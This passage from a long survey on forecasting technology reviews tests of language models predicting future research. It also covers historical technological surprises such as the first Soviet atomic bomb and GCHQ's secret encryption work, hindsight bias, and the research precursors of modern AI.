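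Wu and colleagues scored each predicted date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a date ten months off scores 0.37. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27, while always giving the average date of the events would have scored 0.857. The comparison is not quite fair, because a real forecaster cannot know that average, and all the events used to test GPT-5.4 fell within about seven months. LLaMA 3.3 had the best date score among the models, 0.5, but was the worst at choosing methods. This suggests that the scores depend partly on which dates a model tends to give.

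Wu and colleagues also asked about events that had not yet happened, which avoids this selection. After the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, reached 79.6 percent in April 2026, they asked when an AI system would reach 83 percent. A model passed 83 percent in May, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted. This supports the view that the tested models are too cautious, although it is only one question.

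### Giving a model the right precursors

If ripe precursors make an advance likely, a model given the right precursors should be able to guess what comes next. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. For each target paper, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that had influenced it most, and asked for the new paper's title and abstract. Another model then rated the answer's similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10.

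GPT-5 averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. A reworded copy of the real abstract scored 10, and an unrelated paper from the same broad category scored 1.27. One of the influential papers, picked at random and submitted unchanged as the answer, scored 4.31. Much of GPT-5's score therefore reflects the topic, which is already clear from the precursors. The best result is only about a quarter of the way from 4.31 to a perfect match.

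In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they gave models summaries of two "parent" papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that combined them. A small open model averaged 4.75 out of 10, which usually meant that it identified the right topic but missed the central contribution. Google's much larger gemini-3-pro scored about the same. Training the small model on this task raised its score to 34 percent above gemini-3-pro's, so models can improve at the task beyond what larger general models had achieved.

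In both tests, the researchers chose the precursors by working backwards from the finished paper, whereas a forecaster would have to choose them before the paper existed. Ajith and colleagues tested that step separately by naming a paper's authors and asking which earlier papers would influence their work. On average, only about 7 percent of the top choices were right, even for a GPT-5 system that could search the literature and look up the authors' earlier work. Identifying the relevant precursors among everything in print seems much harder than predicting what a known set might lead to, at least for these models.

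The researchers also simulated a whole year of research, starting in October 2024. Each day, their programs chose teams and references, GPT-5 wrote the abstracts, and the programs added these to the literature for the next day's papers to build on. The simulated papers were less varied than real ones and became less novel as the year went on. This decline largely disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared the papers only with literature from before the simulation, so the later papers were repeating earlier simulated papers rather than drifting back towards old research. A government that used such a simulation to imagine possible futures would see only a few distinct ones, repeated with small variations.

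### The advantage of being vague

A different test lets the forecaster choose what to predict. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on a topic in machine learning and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue. They did this for 52 topics at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 rounds. A separate model then checked the papers from roughly the next four months, about 300 per topic on average, for matches. A round counted as a hit if at least one of the five ideas matched.

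The results depended heavily on how the model received the earlier research. GPT-4.1 scored a hit in 49 percent of rounds when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and in 76 percent when it first condensed recent papers into a paragraph. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95 percent with the same method.

Li and colleagues suspected that the smaller model's ideas were broader. They had a model rate the ideas for generality from 0 to 12 without seeing later papers. GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.5. Across all the rated forecasts, the most specific group matched a later paper 21 percent of the time and the most general group 41 percent. Broad wording gives an idea more chances to match, but the groups also differed in topic and method, so Li and colleagues do not claim that breadth explains the whole gap. Human judges in an earlier version of the study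 often disagreed about what counted as a match.

A hit in 95 percent of rounds could therefore mean little. A forecast such as "Researchers will use language models to analyse medical images" would almost certainly come true but would not help anyone prepare. A fairer test would compare forecasts of similar detail, or give more credit for predicting something that few later papers contain.

### The newest models

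The models in these tests are no longer the best available. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, need to arrive at the central idea of each of 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026.

The procedure resembles the game of Twenty Questions. The model generates a multiple-choice question, such as which area the idea belongs to, and assigns each answer a probability. A second model, which has access to the paper, selects the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, it counts as −log₂(p) bits of help. An answer with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and a more surprising answer, with a probability of one in 1,024, counts as 10. The questions continue until a third model classifies the idea as matching the paper's central object and mechanism.

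Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of help. Wen and colleagues prove that a model needing K bits would have produced the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. For Fable 5.1's median, that minimum is about 1 in 10²¹. Combining three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which raises the minimum to about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶.

These tiny numbers do not mean that the models have poor ideas. Each is a minimum for one particular idea, and a better way of asking questions would raise it. Researchers could also have published vast numbers of other good ideas instead. A human expert might do no better on this measure, since hardly anyone could name in advance the exact contribution of a paper by strangers. Ideas from papers published later in the four months were not noticeably harder for the models to reach, even though the models' knowledge was older by then.

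One of the development papers describes SkillNet, a shared library of skills that AI agents can reuse. The model needed 11.9 bits of help to locate the research area, 32.8 in total to reach the idea of a reusable skill library, 48.2 to reach the right general direction, and 64.1 to reach the central mechanism. A regulator could start work once the idea of a reusable skill library is known, for instance on who is responsible when a shared skill is faulty. But 32.8 bits of help still corresponds to picking one possibility out of more than 7 billion, and it came from a guide that had the paper's summary.

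## How have hidden or overlooked developments surprised governments?

The models in these tests could draw on published research. Governments also have to worry about unpublished research, and they have often misjudged research that anyone could read. Both can lead to technological surprise, which occurs when a capability appears earlier, in a different place or by a different route than a government expected. Nuclear fission, modern encryption, stealth aircraft, Iraq's uranium programme and the Soviet Union's biological weapons all surprised governments, for quite different reasons.

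### The pact that nearly hid a measurement

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". This was a fair judgment of existing methods, which used far more energy than they released. But Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled from Germany to England, thought of a different method. If a neutron, an uncharged particle discovered the year before, could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up further nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard did not know of any element in which this would happen.

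Leo Szilard wanted to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret long before it worked. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think this premature until it was too late. Senior British physicists objected to scientific secrecy. They also thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard had in mind at the time.

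In late 1938 and early 1939, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Physicists then needed to know how many neutrons each split releases, because a chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. If each split releases two neutrons, at least half must split another nucleus, but if it releases 3.5, about 30 percent is enough. In March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5.

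Fermi had answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he now agreed to ask the journal to delay the results. Two leading British physicists promised their support. The plan then depended on Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, who were doing the same experiment. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that a cable might follow. None came for weeks, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their first result. When a cable did arrive at the end of March, it seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, and the French doubted that every laboratory would comply. They also believed in open science and needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. An American press release in February also seemed to have revealed the secret, although it concerned a harmless side effect.

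They refused, and on 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and German scientists wrote to two of their ministries.

Weart thinks the pact nearly succeeded. If it had, it would have hidden a measurement but not the idea of a bomb, which *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes as "common knowledge" in 1939.

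Censorship worked better a year later, as France was falling. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Fermi, under pressure from a senior colleague, had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, got it wrong and gave up on carbon, and they never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. But the secrecy also misled the British, future allies of the United States, who thought carbon an unlikely choice because they were following French scientists who had escaped to England.

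Self-censorship can only hold back results that somebody recognises as dangerous. In June 1940, two researchers at Berkeley published a revealing paper because they had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission.

### What a silence can reveal

Readers abroad may notice when papers on a subject stop appearing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's short profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own.

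Flyorov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck, so he had more reason than most to look for these articles. According to a history by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to that discovery was a signal to the Soviets, but the pact between Hitler and Stalin was another good reason for Americans not to reply.

Flyorov's letter did not alert the Soviet government on its own. A year earlier, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had argued for military work on atomic energy, based on recent papers, most of them published abroad. Soviet spies reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, as Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in a study of the Soviet programme. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that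 the Western work existed.

When a country's scientists stop publishing on a subject, this is stronger evidence of a secret programme if they were unlikely to stop for other reasons. In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance of a secret programme at 20 percent and estimates that such a programme would stop publication in 90 percent of cases. If there was only a 5 percent chance of publication stopping without a programme, the disappearance of papers raises the probability of a programme to 82 percent (0.18 out of 0.22). If that chance was 30 percent, perhaps because a war had moved physicists to other work, the probability rises only to 43 percent (0.18 out of 0.42).

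Flyorov's inference was strong because foreign journals were still arriving and only the nuclear articles were missing. After the war, American analysts had no such pattern to study. By March 1948, the CIA's field reports claimed that no useful scientific information of any kind was leaving the Soviet Union, and secrecy that broad gives no clue about which research matters most.

### A bomb almost four years early

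The Americans knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, and the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to predict when it would have one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how further analysis made the office's estimate "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the office gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest that was even "remotely possible", in the words of the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. A report on 24 August 1949 repeated both dates, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. More than three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it, analysts produced another paper with the 1953 date, according to the National Security Archive.

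The analysts had used the American project as a timetable. The first American reactor ran in December 1942 and the first American bomb exploded 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts believed the Soviets had at best reached the stage of that first reactor. Adding 31 months gives January 1950, which the office called "the absolute lower limit". This worst-case date was wrong by only five months, but the date they considered most probable was wrong by almost four years because they assumed the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans.

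The Soviets were not slower than the Americans, partly because they had precursors that the Americans had lacked. They could read the official American history of the project, they had spies and German scientists, and they knew that a bomb would work. As late as July 1950, the office did not believe that the spies had helped.

The main reason for expecting a delay in the Soviet atomic bomb was a supposed shortage of uranium, but the Soviets were mining poor ore in the Urals that was good enough to use. The United States and Britain had bought nearly all the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own.

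There was evidence of this at the time. In the winter of 1946–47, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a material used in producing uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers showed some of the German calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant, and CIA tests confirmed that it was suitable. From these quantities, analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making far more uranium than their known ore allowed, but the office trusted the ore surveys.

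Steury offers several explanations, including that analysts trained as scientists distrusted reports from spies. The office was also busy with other matters, and none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet atomic project. But it correctly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. That was arguably the more important question, and the office's judgment helped restrain the American response to Soviet provocations.

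Although the forecast had failed, monitoring detected the Soviet nuclear test within days. The United States had begun sending aircraft to collect dust from the upper air, and they picked up radioactive debris from the test. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret and probably did not know it could be detected this way. The warning came too late to prevent anything, but Washington learned of the bomb from its own measurements instead of from a Soviet announcement.

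### Encryption discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that need. In one version, both people start from two public numbers, such as 23 and 5. The first person chooses a secret number, 6, works out 5⁶, divides it by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second chooses 15, does the same and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which they can use as a shared key, although neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 can work out the key by trial and error here, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

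Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with the RSA system in 1977. Neither group knew that mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already found the main ideas. James Ellis showed that such a system was possible in a secret paper of January 1970. Hannigan, a later director of GCHQ, published a facsimile of it in *Front doors and strong locks* in 2016. According to Powerbase's *Government Communications Headquarters*, Ellis lacked the number theory to build a working system. Clifford Cocks devised one in 1973 that was essentially RSA.

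Williamson then set out another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), Schneier describes Williamson's work as remarkably similar to Diffie and Hellman's. He also traces Ellis's starting point to a World War II idea from Bell Laboratories, which the US government had classified. The receiver of a phone call hides it by adding noise to the line, then subtracts the noise.

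GCHQ acknowledged all this only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Most scientists want to publish first, but GCHQ stayed silent because, as Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it.

Intelligence agencies had long had the field nearly to themselves, but their head start was only three or four years. GCHQ had no way to measure how close outsiders were, and the gap could easily have been longer or shorter. The case fits Merton's account of discoveries that become likely once the tools exist and enough people care about the problem. Computers were starting to exchange data over networks, so academics had their own reasons for wanting a better way to share keys. Britain also lost out by keeping its work secret,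 because others built the commercial systems that now protect email and web traffic.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

The mathematics behind stealth aircraft was public from the start. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a way to calculate how waves scatter from the edges of an object. The Soviet authorities saw no military use for it and allowed him to publish it. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971 as part of a routine effort to follow Soviet science.

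A few years later, Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft company Lockheed, read the translation. According to *Skunk Works*, a memoir by Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, the translation let the company predict by computer how strongly an aircraft's shape would show up on radar. A test aircraft flew in 1977. The US defense secretary announced in 1980 that the technology existed, but the government did not show the finished aircraft, the F-117, until 1988.

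The Soviet Union had the theory for edges years before Lockheed, but building an aircraft also required fast computers to apply the theory to the whole shape and electronic controls to keep such an awkward shape in the air. The main difference was probably that someone at Lockheed had the right problem in mind when he read the work. Swanson's fish-oil link had gone unnoticed because no one with the right problem in mind had read the relevant literature. In Lockheed's case, a government translation office made the Soviet work available without knowing what the theory could be used for.

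### The method that Iraq was not supposed to use

In 1991, after the Gulf War, international inspectors in Iraq found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. They had visited the country regularly for years, but their job had been to check the nuclear material that Iraq declared. A defector helped them find the right sites. In June they photographed trucks carrying away large equipment while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air, and Iraq admitted to the programme within weeks.

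Iraq's equipment was for an electromagnetic method that the United States had used during World War II and then abandoned as slow and wasteful. Much of the basic information about it was public. Western governments had concentrated on newer methods and designed their export controls to detect purchases for those. The old method suited Iraq because it required fewer parts that other countries were watching, and a government that wants one bomb and has plenty of oil money does not need an efficient method.

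Specialists had ruled out the method because they asked what a sensible engineer would choose. Rutherford had considered only the methods available in 1933, and American analysts in the 1940s had likewise assumed that nobody would build a bomb from poor ore. In each case the technical judgment was sound, but the experts wrongly assumed that the other side had the same choices or cared about the same costs.

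### A hidden programme behind civilian laboratories

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and at about the same time began to expand its own programme. Much of the programme ran through a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and also did ordinary medical work. The treaty had no inspectors, and the laboratories looked much like a vaccine maker's from outside.

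In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory, but some prominent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Another senior official, known in the West as Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. That year a team led by Meselson was able to visit Sverdlovsk. It mapped the victims' locations on one day in April 1979 and established that the anthrax had come from the military laboratory, because most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of it.

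Journals would have revealed little of this, even to a careful reader. Biological weapons work is harder to detect than uranium enrichment, which needs large, unusual plants, because much of its equipment and training is the same as for medicine. Two people who had worked inside the programme revealed more than years of outside observation had.

### Threats that were not there

Governments that have missed one threat are often too quick to see another. After 1991, American analysts knew that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from them, so they were slower to believe that it had nothing left to hide. Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed seemed to confirm their suspicion, much as the absence of published papers on fission had confirmed Flyorov's. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and a US-led coalition invaded the following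 March. American investigators reported in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991 and that they had found no concerted effort to restart it.

In 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists later showed that samples of it were bee droppings, and other laboratories could not reproduce the main evidence for toxins. The attack that the United States publicised probably never took place, and in the same decade it underestimated the Soviet Union's vast biological weapons programme.

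Fear of a German atomic bomb, which did much to start the American project, was also exaggerated. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was far from building one. Steury's remark that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb is hard to reconcile with this finding, or with the mistake over carbon that Weart describes. The alarm was still reasonable in 1939, because nobody in London or Washington could have known about that mistake, and underestimating Germany's progress would have been far worse than overestimating it.

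### The cost of keeping inventions secret

Secrecy can stop a rival from copying an invention, but it also keeps the invention from people at home. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides the best evidence on both effects, using American patents from World War II. From July 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and suspend the application. Applicants could not appeal, and violators risked two years in prison. Four government bodies reviewed applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. The patent office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, then cancelled nearly all of them at once on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

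Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time before the mass release. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. In an invented example, later patents cite 62 percent of the secret inventions from 1940 and 65 percent of comparable open ones, a gap of minus 3 points. For 1945, the figures are 70 and 65 percent, a gap of plus 5. The difference of 8 points would be an estimate of the harm from longer secrecy, provided that officials chose inventions in the same way throughout the war. Gross found little sign that their standards had changed.

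Longer secrecy made no clear difference to the chance of a later citation across all the patents, but it lowered that chance for firms without government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after allowing for the trend among open patents. Contractors showed no such effect, which may be because they could ask permission to share secret work with other suppliers. The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without suppressing the ideas permanently. The citation records begin only in 1947, but Gross found a similar pattern by tracking new technical words in patent titles.

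Firms that received many secrecy orders also became less likely to patent in the affected areas, and remained so until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms. The firms may have stopped inventing, or only stopped applying for patents. About 10 percent of new chemical terms from patents that officials had not reviewed for secrecy appeared in the product catalogues of the chemical company DuPont. Almost none from secret patents appeared there in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

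The policy kept the inventions out of print. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in books or other patents than new words from open ones, but then their use jumped. This is good evidence that readers learned little about the inventions while they were secret, though it doesn't show what spies learned. Gross left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which Soviet agents penetrated even though its patents stayed secret much longer. Secrecy can thus fail against a determined rival and still hold back domestic firms, which don't have spies to get them the information.

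### Five ways to be surprised

The cases point to five mechanisms, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Mechanism | Clearest example | What could have reduced the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Public groundwork with a hidden final step | Fission research after mid-1940 | Access to unpublished work |
| Open work that the right people did not read or value | Ufimtsev's theory in the Soviet Union | Readers who know the practical problems as well as the theory |
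| A route that experts had ruled out | Iraq's wartime method | Asking what a rival could do if cost did not matter |
| The right capability at the wrong date | The first Soviet bomb | A wider range of dates and a plan for the earliest |
| Secrecy that also blinds one's own side | Britain's view of carbon | Controlled sharing with allies and domestic researchers |

Only the second remedy depends mainly on reading more. Better literature searches would not have exposed Cocks's scheme or Biopreparat, just as they reveal little about unpublished research at AI companies today. Biopreparat also fits the table badly, because the Soviets hid a whole organisation, not just a final step, and the visible evidence had an innocent explanation.

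The mechanisms can also occur together. Analysts misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb because they had ruled out poor ore and did not believe that spies had passed on the American design work. The five cases also do not show how common each mechanism is. They are well known because they were surprises, so the list leaves out correct forecasts that have been forgotten, just as Project Hindsight left out failed weapons.

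### Would anyone have known?

After a surprise, investigators usually find that the signs were there. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was "hindsight bias". In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) measured this bias by giving students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome as the real one.

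Students who did not know the result gave a British victory over the Gurkas a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who were not told a result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In every comparison, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the Gurkas had won paid more attention to the British soldiers' suffering from heat and cold (Fischhoff, 1974, *Hindsight*).

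In further experiments, he asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or to guess how uninformed students had answered. The reported outcome still influenced their answers. In another study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and were later asked to recall their predictions. After three to six months, 84 percent remembered being more confident than they really had been about things they believed had happened.

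Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a substantial difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures include *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), who tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in their main analysis and only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. Still, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and patent disputes, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size evidently depends on the people and the task.

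Hindsight bias can lead inquiries into intelligence failures to overestimate how predictable a surprise was. A chapter published by the CIA (1999) says that knowing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability, but Fischhoff's calculation was that it roughly doubles the odds, which is a smaller change. If an inquiry decides that a surprise was 80 percent likely, the odds are 4 to 1. Halving them to correct for the bias gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A bias of that size would make investigators too harsh, but it could not make an unforeseeable event look obvious. The bias may be stronger after a national humiliation than in an experiment that uses a short passage about Nepal.

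The CIA chapter suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable. For the Soviet bomb, it clearly would have. If the first test had come in 1953, historians could have pointed to the shortage of good ore, the export controls and a 1948 report that Soviet leaders were seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. Nobody could have known that the date would be August 1949. The CIA's director said afterwards that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, which is defensible only if one counts from the earliest date it gave and ignores the date it called most probable.

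The office's own report of June 1947, two years before the test, noted that the calcium implied a bigger project than the ore could support. The analysts could not have known which figure was wrong, but the contradiction gave them good reason to widen their range of dates, and they narrowed it instead. Steury writes that the office's neglect of the calcium seems incredible "in retrospect". Fischhoff's experiments cast doubt on that kind of judgment, but this one does not rest on hindsight alone, because the analysts had noted the contradiction at the time.

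The other surprises look less avoidable. The Soviet authorities had little reason in 1962 to connect a theory of edges with aircraft, and a censor would have had as much reason to suppress thousands of harmless papers. If Iraq had turned out in 1991 to have no secret programme, the lack of suspicious purchases would have seemed good evidence of that, as it should have in 2002. At Sverdlovsk, governments had enough evidence to suspect an accident but not to infer the size of the weapons programme behind it.

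Fischhoff proposed that anyone judging an old decision should disguise the case, send it to people in the same profession and ask what they would have done. An intelligence agency could do this by giving analysts its files from before a surprise, mixed with files from times when nothing happened. It would have to choose obscure cases, because analysts already know when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb.

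## Which earlier research led to modern AI, and was its progress foreseen?

Unlike the Soviet bomb or Britain's early work on encryption, modern AI grew mostly out of research that anyone could read. It drew on control theory, numerical analysis, video games, linguistics and machine translation, where most people were not working on AI. Even forecasters who followed AI closely have mostly underestimated its progress, especially in mathematics.

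### Gradients from control theory

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient methods train it by working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The most direct method of working this out, changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, would need 12 million reruns to adjust a network with 12 million weights once.

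Backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the error, using one forward run and one backward run. For example, a tiny network multiplies its input, 2, by a weight of 3, then multiplies the result, 6, by a weight of 4. It outputs 24, but the right answer is 20. The error is half the square of the difference, so a small rise in the output raises the error 4 times as much. The second weight multiplies 6, so its effect on the error is 4 × 6 = 24. The middle value's effect is 4 × 4 = 16, and the first weight multiplies 2, so its effect is 16 × 2 = 32. Each step backward reuses the previous step's result. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the calculation typically takes only two or three times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights it has.

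Control theorists, who study how to steer systems such as aircraft, were using the principle behind backpropagation by the early 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient general version in a master's thesis that, as *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes, did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos worked out another version in 1974 and David Parker a third in 1985. David Rumelhart and colleagues made the method famous in 1986, and they learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery. Neural networks of any useful size needed an efficient way to calculate gradients, but its discovery did not depend on any one of these people.

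Other links to control theory look like precursors only in hindsight. In a residual network, a design from 2015, each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) that this closely resembles Euler's method, an old way of solving differential equations in small steps. Researchers noticed the resemblance after the networks existed, so it doesn't show that the design depended on Euler's method.

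### Chips for games and labels for pictures

Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks, which have many layers, existed by the end of the 1980s. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames unsuitable hardware for much of the delay that followed. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another, while a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers wanted them.

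Video game players paid for the development of the graphics chips that image-recognition networks later used. These chips speed up the drawing of images, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that the mathematics is strikingly similar to what the networks require. Ordinary processors could do the same work, but at greater expense. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, with a paper a year later that reported doing the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

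Large labelled datasets came from linguistics and crowd work. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships built at Princeton University. Tens of thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked which pictures belonged in each category. Language models learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the right answers, so they did not strictly need ImageNet. It helped them indirectly, because results on it convinced researchers and investors that deep networks worked.

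### From translation to chatbots

In 2014 the best neural translation programs encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program use every word of the original and calculate how much weight to give each one, which they called attention. The program scores each word, raises the constant e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

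That program still processed words in order. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which relies on attention alone and can process all the words of a training text at once. This suited graphics chips very well. They tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, and little in the results suggested that it would lead to a general-purpose chatbot.

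In the same month, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program on human preferences. People compared two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and a second network learned to predict which one they would prefer. It gives each clip a score r and estimates the chance that a person prefers A to B as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88 percent. The formula for this comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and dates from 1952 in this form. The main program is then trained to earn high scores. OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

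| Precursor | Source field | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Control theory, numerical analysis | No practical one for large networks, but several people discovered it |
| Graphics chips | Video games | Ordinary processors at far greater cost, and later custom AI chips |
| Large labelled datasets | Linguistics, crowd work | Yes for language models, which can learn from unlabelled text |
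| Attention and the transformer | Machine translation | Older networks that need much more computing power |
| Learning from human preferences | Reinforcement learning, statistics | Partly: example answers written by people, or feedback from another AI |

The table's last column depends on judgments about what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can test directly. The table also leaves out the web, which supplied most of the training text. Efficient gradient computation, text and cheap parallel computing look the hardest to replace, and most of the people who provided each one had no interest in chatbots.

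### How much did the transformer matter?

One study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power AI needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) then tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing power.

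The largest gains depended on scale. The researchers compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, rather than the very largest, gives a 352-fold reduction. A second improvement, from 2022, was to train smaller models on more text, which reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. All the other improvements the researchers could account for gave a combined factor of 2.6.

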